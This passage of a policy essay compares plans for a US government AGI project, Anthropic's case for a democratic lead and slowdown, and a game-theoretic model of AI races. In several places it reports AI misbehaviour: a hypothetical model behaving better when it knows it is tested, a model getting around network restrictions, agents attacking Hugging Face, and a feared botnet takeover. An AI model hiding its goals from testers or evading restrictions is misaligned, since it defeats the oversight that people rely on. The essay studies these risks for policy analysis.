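| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks the safety work and another estimates the danger | A superficial fix hides a problem, or officials adjust the estimate to suit a decision |
| Intelligence and scenario planning | A separate body tracks rivals and prepares for crises | The project races a rival that isn't close, or a crisis turns into a war |
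| Verification project | Research on ways to check compliance with an AI treaty | Countries that want to slow down can't, because they can't check on each other |
| Automated research plan | Limits on AI systems that do AI research | Research moves too fast for people to supervise |

Most of these features depend on the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe for a particular use. The technical teams would have to present one to the Board before training a large model, at the end of the main stage of training, before anyone in the project used the model, and each time they gave it new permissions. The Board's members would be experts in catastrophic AI risk. They could refuse to let the teams proceed, and an act of Congress would make their decisions binding.

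Hastings-Woodhouse models her rules on nuclear regulation. American regulators expect a reactor's designers to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can calculate a comparable number for an AI system. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that researchers can't yet write full safety cases for models much more advanced than today's, and she concludes that the project will probably have to pause. A government that adopted her rules would in effect be agreeing to delay AGI until the science improved, and she doesn't estimate how long that would take.

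Her limits on automated research would also slow the plan in *Situational Awareness* to have millions of AI researchers align the next generation of AI. If AI made research 30 times faster, she argues, people might need to spend at least 30 times as many hours reviewing it. A project with 20 reviewers would then need at least 600 who all understand the work. She wants a hard limit on the acceleration instead.

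She sees one real advantage in a government monopoly. Private companies weaken their safety rules when they fear that a less careful competitor will overtake them, but a single project could apply one set of limits to everybody. This removes the competition between American companies, but competition with China would remain and could put the same pressure on the Board.

### Secrecy against safety review

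A government AGI project has to keep its work from spies and still let someone outside the chain of command find its mistakes. Harris and Harris want remote sites, intrusive vetting, constant monitoring of employees' communications, and inspections of their personal phones and laptops. They have good reasons, since researchers told them that an idea worth billions of dollars could take ten minutes to explain. But they complain that AI companies use their policy teams to filter what the government hears, and they want overseers to talk directly and constantly to the researchers. A researcher who knows that security officers read her messages may hesitate to tell an overseer that her boss is wrong.

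The brothers would protect such whistleblowers by law. Hastings-Woodhouse adds a formal procedure from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where an employee can make a technical objection and a panel of three people reviews it, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command. Someone else can present the objection to keep the employee anonymous. Anonymity would help in a large department, but in a secret project perhaps only four people have seen a given test result, and their manager can guess which of them complained.

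She suggests recruiting Board members from independent groups such as METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI. Members would have the same access as the project's contractors. This would bring in outside knowledge, but once members had clearances, they could no longer discuss what they saw with their former colleagues. Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute have warned that a large body of safety research can rest on one shared mistake. A secret project is more vulnerable to this because few people with different assumptions can read its research.

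Public reporting wouldn't solve the problem either. If the project were a defense contract, the Pentagon's inspector general could investigate it and report to Congress twice a year. The Pentagon would have to publish the report within 60 days, but it could remove anything that might endanger national security. It would almost certainly remove a finding that the country's most powerful military system might disobey orders.

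In 1945, four Manhattan Project physicists advised the Interim Committee, which counseled the president on nuclear energy, but they weren't full members and nobody had to follow their advice. Many other scientists on the project disagreed with the four about using the bomb on Japan and said so in the Franck Report and the Szilard Petition, which didn't change the decision. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the experts in her plan to have votes for this reason.

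The Gladstone report is a small example of the conflict. The brothers consider what the United States should do in a tight final race with China if it doesn't trust its control techniques, but they blacked out the answer. They told Perrigo that an unredacted version had circulated in the White House. The advice may well be sensible, but most alignment researchers can't check whether it would work.

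Testing also takes time that a project in a race may not have. Harris and Harris want leaders with different responsibilities to approve major training runs in a way that is "balanced and fast". Hastings-Woodhouse's checkpoints would be slower. If the Board took three weeks to study each of the first three safety cases, reviewing one model would take nine weeks. The teams could do other work during each review, but they couldn't move that model to its next stage.

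The project would also have to decide who inside it may know what. Intelligence agencies divide secrets into compartments so that a spy in one office can't learn what another is doing. But safety findings are hard to divide this way. For example, the alignment team might notice that a model behaves oddly when it sees a certain string of numbers, while the security team knows that someone has tampered with a shipment of server parts. Only a person who knew both facts would suspect a Chinese backdoor.

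The brothers would address this by putting people in charge who can see everything relevant to security, control and capabilities. That is sensible, but it gives a very small group even more power. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers weekly meetings between the safety, audit and risk teams. She would also put research on treaty verification outside the secret project, with lighter clearances and foreign partners, because this research reveals little about the AI models. Alignment research is harder to move outside because explaining how a model learned to deceive its testers, for example, may require describing how the project trained it.

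### An ambiguous training run

Suppose the project is halfway through training its largest model. The model behaves better when it seems to know it is being tested. Some researchers think it is hiding its real goals, while others think it has merely learned what tests look like. Intelligence officers then report that the best Chinese project is two months behind.

Under Hastings-Woodhouse's rules, any member of the technical staff who suspects an extreme and imminent risk can have the run stopped by calling a designated colleague. While on duty, that colleague must stay away from the model so that it can't talk them out of acting. Within about an hour, the person who called explains their reasons to the audit and risk teams. If the teams find the threat credible, it goes to the Board and a senior official in the executive branch within several more hours. This is fast by current standards.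 The OpenAI training run in which a model got around its network restrictions that September went on for about two and a half hours.

A suspicion is enough to stop the run, but to restart it the technical teams would need to present a safety case and win a supermajority of the Board. Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't specify the size of the Board or the majority. The nuclear agencies she takes as models have up to five members, and if a five-member Board needed a two-thirds majority, two members could keep the run stopped. In this example, those two members probably should, because researchers who can't explain the model's behavior can hardly prove that it is safe.

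The news about China isn't supposed to affect the Board's vote, because she wants the Board to judge technical safety and leave strategy to others. She concedes that fear of a competitor may influence it anyway. If the pause looks likely to last, the government would tell China about it, offer evidence of the danger if it could, and seek a treaty. She doesn't say what the United States should do if China responds by speeding up. The president could order an immediate halt, but Congress would pass a law giving the Board the final say on whether to resume training. A president who believed that China was two months from a decisive advantage would still want to restart the run, and his lawyers would look for a legal way around the Board.

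Another danger is that the worried employee is a Chinese agent. Hastings-Woodhouse considers letting staff only request a pause, but decides that letting them start one immediately is more cautious, since nobody can rule out a loss of control within hours. A spy could waste about an hour before more senior people had to agree to the pause.

Harris and Harris would give the decision to several leaders responsible for strategy, security and control. They say the project must be able to halt if technical data show that controlling superintelligence is too difficult under current conditions, or if there are signs of a serious security breach. They ask how many people should have to approve a major decision, but leave the answer to the project's designers. Perrigo takes them to mean that the leaders responsible for precautions could block a more powerful system, but Harris and Harris don't say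 whether one refusal would be enough, or how much evidence would show that control was too difficult.

The brothers recognize that real warnings might be ambiguous and easy to dismiss, and they want leaders who can resist a quick fix. They would also question the two-month lead, which might be zero if Chinese spies had already copied the half-trained model. If the lead was real, the project would try to extend it by sabotaging the Chinese effort, which could buy time for alignment or start a much larger conflict. They warn that continuing the training run without reliable control could create more problems than it solves. They don't say whose view would prevail if the strategist wants to continue and the control official wants to stop.

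So an ambiguous result would stop the run under Hastings-Woodhouse's rules, but would only lead to an argument under the brothers' rules. Her rules are much better for alignment, provided the president and Congress don't change them as soon as they become inconvenient. The brothers' looser rules are easier for a government to accept, mainly because they postpone the hardest decision.

### Aguirre's program without AGI

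Chessen and Martell (2025) would model the project on the Apollo program rather than the Manhattan Project because Apollo involved the whole of society, but they still want American leadership in AGI. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, rejects that goal. In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024), the day after the Commission's report came out, he called an AGI race "a suicide race".

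His colleague Anthony Aguirre describes what a country could build instead in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He defines AGI as a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, each at or above the level of the most capable people. He thinks AI that lacks at least one of these properties can remain a tool. A self-driving car, for example, is autonomous but does only one thing. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman at that narrow task and needed about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4.

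He wants public and nonprofit development of such tools, with national security agencies helping to secure them. A government could run this as a national program, and the alignment problem would be smaller. People would make the important decisions, and developers would have to estimate the probability that an autonomous part would fail and justify that estimate. He hopes for mathematical proof of some safety properties, such as a person's ability to shut the system down. Researchers can already write such proofs for short programs, but doing so for a large AI system would be extremely ambitious.

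To keep anyone from building superintelligence, he would cap the total computation behind any AI output at 10²⁷ operations, more than any system had used when he wrote. He would also cap the speed at 10²⁰ operations per second. Security features in the chips would help enforce both caps. The United States and China would each have to decide for their own reasons not to build superintelligence, and then agree on ways to check that neither was building it.

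Aguirre acknowledges that the caps would weaken as algorithms improved. In image recognition, the computation needed for the same performance has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most advanced systems improved at the same rate, after five years a developer could stay under the cap and match a system that would once have needed nearly 100 times as much computation. Governments would have to keep lowering the caps, and companies would oppose each reduction.

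Aguirre makes a strong objection to both project designs, though he wrote before either appeared. He argues that once people have spent a fortune on a powerful system, they will be under enormous pressure to use it and others will try to steal it, so it is dangerous to build first and decide about safety later. Hastings-Woodhouse partly avoids this problem by requiring a safety case before training begins. But her Board would still be part of an organization that exists to build AGI, and every pause would leave expensive data centers idle.

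He also thinks that having each generation of AI align the next won't work. He imagines a fern that charms a first grader into caring for it. The child writes instructions for a second grader, who does the same for a third grader, and so on up to the chief executive of General Motors. Every step might seem to succeed, but the company would still do what its executives and shareholders wanted. The analogy assumes its conclusion, because the fern can't check anything. People can check a good deal of what a slightly smarter AI does, at least in the early steps.

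The best objection to Aguirre is that China might not cooperate. Harris and Harris report that no national security professional they spoke to took the idea of cooperation seriously, and that chips able to enforce an agreement are years away. If the United States built only tools in the meantime, China could build AGI. Aguirre would answer that nobody can control superintelligence, so China would gain nothing by building it. That may be true in the long run, but a Chinese government that controlled its AGI for just a year could do a lot of damage.

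Another difficulty, which Aguirre concedes, is that people might easily turn a very general and capable tool into an autonomous system. Someone who stole an American tool could do this, so Aguirre's program would need much of the security that the brothers recommend.

The Gladstone report is closer to Aguirre's position than its title suggests. It recommends that the project develop the narrowest tools that would give America a lasting advantage, unless and until the project can be confident of controlling something broader. The report, Aguirre and Hastings-Woodhouse all call for chips that can verify compliance with an international agreement. Hastings-Woodhouse cites an estimate that researchers could build convincing prototypes in about 18 months of concerted work. A program that started when the Gladstone report came out in April 2025 would finish them around October 2026, and the government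 could have started it without deciding whether to build AGI.

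## Anthropic's argument for a democratic lead

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a version of the race argument that doesn't require a government project. Private companies would keep building the models, and the government's main job would be to keep advanced chips away from China. Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, have argued since October 2024 that democracies must stay ahead in AI. In September 2026, Amodei added that democracies should use their lead to slow down.

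### From an entente to chip controls

Amodei set out the idea in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, calling it an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. Its lead would give it military superiority. The coalition would also share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it, until even its adversaries were better off giving up the competition and taking the same deal. Aschenbrenner had proposed a similar offer four months earlier. Most of the essay is about what AI could do if things go well, so Amodei largely takes it for granted that the coalition can control its own systems.

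Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, from January 2025, is narrower. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just released models that came close to the best American ones in some respects and cost less to train. Amodei thought this made American limits on chip sales more important, though some people took it as proof that the limits had failed. Developers keep finding ways to get more out of each chip, and he guessed that the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling by a factor of about four each year. But companies spend the savings on more capable models. If a new method makes every chip four times as productive, all countries with chips gain, but a country with a million chips still has 20 times as much computing power as one with 50,000.

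He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027, and thought it would take millions of chips. If China got that many, it and the United States would both have such AI, and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. If China didn't get the chips, the United States and its allies would have the technology to themselves for a while. Since AI can help build better AI, they might turn that temporary lead into a lasting one.

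In this essay, Amodei argues that America should use export controls to keep its lead and prevent Chinese military dominance. He doesn't discuss alignment. In a footnote, he says he doesn't want to deny China the benefits of AI in science and medicine, but he doesn't explain how China would receive them.

### Two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic developed the same contrast in *2028*, a policy paper it published on 14 May 2026. The paper describes two versions of the year 2028, by which time the company expects "transformative" AI to have arrived.

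| | Democracies well ahead | China close behind |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Tighter controls widen the gap in computing power | China buys, smuggles or remotely uses American chips |
| Best models | America leads by 12 to 24 months, and its lead is growing | China is a few months behind |
| Adoption | AI speeds up American science and industry | China puts slightly weaker models to better use |
| World market | Most countries run on American AI | Chinese companies win customers with cheap systems that are good enough |
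| Cybersecurity | American defenders shut out Chinese hackers | Chinese hackers get further into critical infrastructure |
| Rules for AI | Democracies set them and gain leverage over Beijing | Authoritarian governments shape them |

Anthropic wants the US government to bring about the better outcome by closing the gaps in its chip controls, promoting sales of American AI abroad, and helping companies stop what Anthropic calls distillation attacks, in which Chinese developers use thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect an American model's answers and train their own models on them.

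Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Yet it puts the American lead in models at "at least several months", which is small given that advantage in chips. Anthropic attributes this to Chinese companies getting around export controls. Prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models on American chips in Southeast Asia, which they can do because American law restricts the sale of chips but not their remote use. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close that gap, but the Senate had not passed the bill when Anthropic published its paper.

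That is probably part of the explanation. But even a company that breaks no rules may find it cheaper to follow than to lead, because it already knows which approaches work. If so, stricter controls would add less to the lead than Anthropic hopes.

Safety is a small part of the paper. Anthropic argues that in a close race, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models without enough testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate them. It reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of last year. In an American government test that used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These are good reasons to worry about misuse, but they provide little evidence about whether either country's developers could control a superintelligence.

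Anthropic uses the word "alignment" in the paper only for the ties between America and its partners. Neither of the paper's scenarios includes the United States losing control of its own AI while two years ahead, a strange omission for a company so concerned with that danger. In *Anthropic CEO says limiting China's access to AI chips is existentially important*, 404 Media had already responded to Amodei's January 2025 essay by objecting that an American AI dystopia and a Chinese one were not the only choices.

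This paper offers China less than it was offered in 2024. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts and thinks they will go best if America has a large lead. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took a similar view on the day the paper came out, when the two governments were discussing AI safeguards at a summit in Beijing. According to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026), Bessent said America's lead was the reason Beijing was interested. He may be right, though he was speaking for the country that was ahead.

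### Using the lead to slow down

In the better scenario for 2028, the American lead keeps growing and nobody gives up any of it to proceed more carefully. Four months after that scenario was published, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly.

He gives two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July had also alarmed him. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents that is more capable but no better aligned could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the internet.

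Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, so studying them for alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. He believes that if a slowdown gave researchers "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Companies would keep training models but would take the time to align them and have outsiders confirm the results.

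His plan has three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
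3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The lead over China limits the second step. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports the argument that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because Chinese projects will overtake them if they slow down more. Amodei adds that those projects would take the alignment risks that American companies "are carefully preventing", and that even if they avoided disaster, they could dominate democracies militarily.

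Amodei thinks that a Chinese lead would be dangerous whether or not China's leaders could control their superintelligence. This is an improvement on *Situational Awareness*, where the fear of a Chinese victory depends on that control. But his praise for American companies is hard to accept in an essay prompted by an American company's agents attacking another company, especially since he admits that milder incidents have happened at Anthropic.

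Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) reports that, to protect America's lead, Amodei asks the US government to block sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centers abroad. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he wants stronger protection against model theft and distillation. Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'* (2026) quotes his prediction that these measures would widen the lead significantly over the next three to five years.

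Anthropic estimated in May that America was at least several months ahead, which may not be enough for a slowdown of a year or two. Export controls would add to the lead gradually, but Amodei fears a dangerous swarm within 6 to 12 months. So unless China also slowed down, America would have to rely on its existing lead for the first part of the slowdown.

### Amodei and Aschenbrenner

Amodei reasons about the lead in essentially the same way as Aschenbrenner. Both want to give up some of America's lead in exchange for alignment research, but think giving up all of it would be reckless. Both argue that winning, or at least staying ahead, helps alignment.

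Their plans for doing this differ. Aschenbrenner would save the lead for the middle of an intelligence explosion, when a secret government project might stop for six months. Amodei wants to begin now, before AI systems can build their successors without human help, and he would leave the work with private companies. He would put the same limits on all of them so that, as with Aschenbrenner's merger, no company would have to slow down while its American rivals caught up.

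Amodei also puts more effort into slowing China down than Aschenbrenner does. If chip controls delay Chinese developers by a month, American developers could in principle spend that month on safety. Aschenbrenner wants to keep American secrets from China too, but he expected China to be able to build enough chips and power plants of its own.

Aschenbrenner and Anthropic also differ about what a lead is worth, although Anthropic isn't consistent on this. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months could decide everything. Anthropic's *2028* says the word "race" gives the false impression of a finish line, and describes a continuing contest instead. A government that believed this would have less reason to fear slowing down than one that agreed with Aschenbrenner, because it wouldn't expect falling behind for a while to be final. But in January 2025 Amodei thought a temporary lead might become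 permanent, and *2028* describes a similar cycle in which the lead reinforces itself.

### How much of the danger Anthropic has shown

Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he objects that Amodei goes from "China is authoritarian" and "China might lead" to "China could dominate the world" without showing the steps in between. Different countries could lead in models, robots and factories. Somebody still has to mine the minerals for AI-driven drones, build the drones, and train units to use them. Bauschard wants to know which capability China would have, whether America could counter it, and how long the advantage would last.

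In the ChinAI article *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeff Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes a related objection to the 2028 paper. Anthropic claims that a government could field a new AI capability "in weeks, not years". Ding studied more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies and found that they spread slowly. Electricity, for example, took decades to transform armies, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. He also disputes the assumption that China would be better at adopting AI, pointing out that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate.

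Ding is less convincing on timing. He mocks Anthropic for moving its forecast for transformative AI from 2026 to 2028, but the company wrote that it expected such systems by 2028, which is consistent with Amodei's earlier forecast of 2026 or 2027. He also gives little weight to the possibility that AI will speed up its own adoption, although he concedes that AI could differ from earlier technologies.

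Anthropic's best evidence is the surveillance China has already carried out in Xinjiang, where security agencies have used facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications on a scale that human officers alone couldn't manage. Like Aschenbrenner, Anthropic argues that powerful AI could free dictators from depending on people to carry out their orders. This is a well-supported reason to fear what the Chinese government would do to its own citizens with better AI. It is weaker evidence of a danger to people in other countries, because the Chinese government doesn't need the world's best model to watch its own citizens, and wouldn't be able to rule people abroad just by having it.

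Anthropic also gives one example of the kind Bauschard asks for. Its Claude Mythos Preview model, which it gave to selected partners in April 2026, can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks on its own. Using it, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in a month as in an average month of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure.

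Ding grants that this claim is partly valid, though Chinese law is unclear about what companies must report to the state. He doubts that AI will help attackers more than defenders. The example shows that a lead of even a few months could matter in cyberwarfare, but not that China could dominate the world's democracies, most of which have nuclear-armed allies.

### Anthropic's commercial interest

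Anthropic sells the models it wants to protect from Chinese competition. Its three policies would deny its Chinese rivals chips, stop them from learning from its products, and help American companies sell abroad. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed the slowdown. If every company slowed down equally, the leader would stay in front. Amodei himself says that coordinated pacing wouldn't sacrifice "commercial advantage".

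Liu Shaoshan, a Chinese robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, told the Global Times that technology companies have strong short-term incentives to make AI look more powerful and dangerous than it is. The Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and has its own interests, but his point about incentives is reasonable.

The company can reply that it has also acted against its interests. Speaking for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that it was the only leading AI company to refuse its models to businesses anywhere whose majority owners are in China or other restricted countries. That must have lost it some customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI companies closely, says in *On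 Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that it does this sometimes but not always.

Some of Anthropic's claims don't depend on trusting the company. Outsiders can count chips, and KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation in the same month as the first essay. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation. Anthropic's predictions most need independent support, especially that controls could produce a lead of one to two years and that a Chinese lead would bring military domination.

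### The response to the slowdown proposal

The leaders of the other companies were supportive, but none committed their company to a slower pace. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Altman endorsed pacing and the first step, while Musk named no policy.

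President Trump rejected the proposal within two days. According to Reuters' *China state newspaper blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*, he said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins". He then called the demands for a slowdown part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake America. Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

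Trump's answer matters for Aschenbrenner's plan as well as Amodei's. America had a lead, the head of a leading AI company asked to use some of it for safety, and the president treated the lead as a reason to refuse. Two weeks later, Trump signed the voluntary accord on auditors and internal controls, and his government agreed with China on a channel for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed both, but neither requires anyone to slow down.

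Chinese officials and state media focused on the export controls. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt the global governance of AI, and the Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the newspaper that Amodei contradicted himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to widen America's lead over it. The two aims can be compatible, since countries often negotiate from strength. But in his third step, Amodei asks China to help slow down AI while he tries to slow China down anyway, and he offers it little in return except a lower risk of catastrophe.

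Distrust of Anthropic extends beyond officials. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who wrote the day after Amodei's essay came out that he especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. He wants the best models to be open and cheap for everyone, and an American lead secured by chip controls is unlikely to change his view.

In the sequel, Amodei proposes laws to implement pacing. One would require a company to wait, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day waiting period, which would delay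 the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four if it continued throughout the period of rapid progress. These estimates come from a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are uncertain, but the delays are much shorter than an extra year or two.

Lifland thinks even two years would be too short. He expects making superintelligence safe with high confidence to take many years, far longer than the American lead, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to get a deal with China. If China refused, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, but also that AI's benefits are great and that he believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz would like him to say whether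 he would support an indefinite pause if China and everyone else joined it, since a no would mean that China is not the main reason Anthropic keeps building.

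## How much time for safety a lead provides

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both treat an American lead over China as time the United States could spend on alignment. They give different figures for how much time they want, and the lead has to last that long whatever China does while the United States waits.

### Subtracting a delay from a lead

Situational Awareness compares a two-year lead with a two-month lead and suggests that safety might require a six-month delay. If China keeps working at its usual pace during the delay, the sum is simple:

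lead left = lead at the start − length of the delay

A six-month delay would reduce a two-year lead to 18 months, but it would put a country that started two months ahead four months behind.

Aschenbrenner also suggests the gentler method of moving a large share of computing power from capabilities to alignment research. If this halved America's rate of progress while China continued at full speed, China would gain half a month every month. A two-year lead would then last four years, and a two-month lead would last four months. These figures are rough, because halving the computing power might slow progress by more than half or by less.

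A lead provides much less time for safety if China steals the model. Suppose the United States is two years ahead, finishes an automated AI researcher and pauses for six months to study it. If a spy copies the weights on the first day, China starts level. If China then works as fast as the United States would have, it is six months ahead when the United States resumes. If it has only enough chips to work half as fast, it is still three months ahead. Against a country that can steal models, a lead provides little more time than the age of the newest stolen model plus the time needed to get that model running.

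Subtraction may also underestimate how much time a lead provides. A trailing country can copy methods that already work and train its models on the leader's outputs. If the leader stopped, the follower would have less to copy and might slow down as it caught up. It is hard to say how much this would help, because no leading country has ever stopped.

### A mathematical model of the race

In a real race, each side decides how careful to be partly by guessing what the other will do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a simple model of this decision. The model applies to any group of competing AI teams and is not specific to China.

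Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability equal to the winning team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is large, capability affects who wins more than safety levels do, so a team gains less by reducing its precautions.

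A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its hostility towards the rival. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind which of them succeeds, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

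The case closest to Aschenbrenner's argument is the one in which every team knows every team's capability. Call the gap between the best team and the second Δ. To win, the second team has to take precautions that are lower than the leader's by more than Δ. Winning is therefore worth at most s − Δ to the second team, while losing is worth s(1 − e). It has no reason to gamble as long as losing is worth at least as much as winning, so the leader can afford a safety level of

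s = Δ ÷ e

or complete safety if Δ is larger than e.

This supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead can allow for more safety, but how much depends on hostility. A team that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter enemy (e = 1) can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. Doubling its lead to 0.6 or halving the hostility would cut the risk to 40%. A policy that increases both the lead and the hostility could fail to reduce the risk. For example, if chip controls raised the lead from 0.3 to 0.36 but raised hostility from 0.5 to 0.6, the risk would stay at 40%.

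To find the risk before anyone knows who will be ahead, Armstrong and colleagues average over all the capabilities that n teams might have. The chance of disaster is:

- if no team knows any capability, even its own: 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ reaches en
- if each team knows only its own: 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)), or (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) once μ reaches en − e + 1
- if every team knows everything: 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)), plus (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) once μ is above e.

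If two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 know nothing, each wins half the time. When a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and each extra win is worth s × e. But lowering safety also makes disaster more likely in the half of races the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en) = ½, so the chance of disaster is 50%.

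If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of half that capability. The stronger of the two teams always wins, and its capability averages two-thirds, so average safety is one-third and the chance of disaster is 67%. If each team also knows the other's capability, the leader's safety equals its lead, which also averages one-third, so the risk is again 67%.

The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

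| What the teams know | μ = 1, e = 1 | μ = 1, e = 0.5 | μ = 2, e = 1 | μ = 2, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 56% | 33% | 19% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% | 42% | 23% |

Less hostility between teams lowers the risk, unless the risk is already zero. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own position nor their rival's. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to drop its precautions, and so does a leader that knows its rival is close. When teams already know their own position, also learning their rival's raises the risk from 33% to 42% if ability matters a lot and the teams are bitter enemies, but lowers it from 56% to 42% if ability matters less and hostility is moderate.

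So better intelligence about China's AI program wouldn't automatically make the United States more careful. The government could slow down if it learned that China was far behind, but would feel pressure to hurry if it learned that China was close. The table's averages are also for teams that start level, so they are too pessimistic for a country that already knows it is well ahead.

Extra teams usually make matters worse. With μ and e both equal to 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80% if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. This gives some support for merging the American companies, which Aschenbrenner expects. Armstrong and colleagues also recommend mergers. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against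 many others.

The model leaves out a great deal, some of which Armstrong and colleagues point out themselves:

- Every team is equally hostile to every other, though OpenAI presumably minds losing to Google less than the Pentagon minds losing to China.
- Teams know capabilities either exactly or not at all.
- They choose their safety level once. Nobody can see a worrying test result halfway through and decide to use up some of the lead.
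- Safety only slows a team down. In reality, alignment research might make a system more useful, and one team could share its methods with another.
- Everyone knows how likely a given level of precaution is to prevent a disaster, which is what Aschenbrenner and his critics disagree about most.
- There is no theft, sabotage or war.
- The first AI settles everything. If a country could come second and recover, it would have less reason to gamble.

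Because so much is missing, the percentages are not estimates of any real risk. The relation between lead, hostility and safety is more useful because it doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

### The two endings of AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, includes several of the things the model lacks. It describes in detail a race between OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. The scenario is not evidence, and its authors write that they are not particularly attached to this version of events. But they had to decide how large the lead was, how OpenBrain used it and whether that was enough.

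In February 2027, Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model in under two hours by copying about 4% of it from each of 25 servers. By August, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain. DeepCent has 10% of the world's AI computing power, and OpenBrain has 20%. AI systems make research ten times faster at DeepCent and 25 times faster at OpenBrain.

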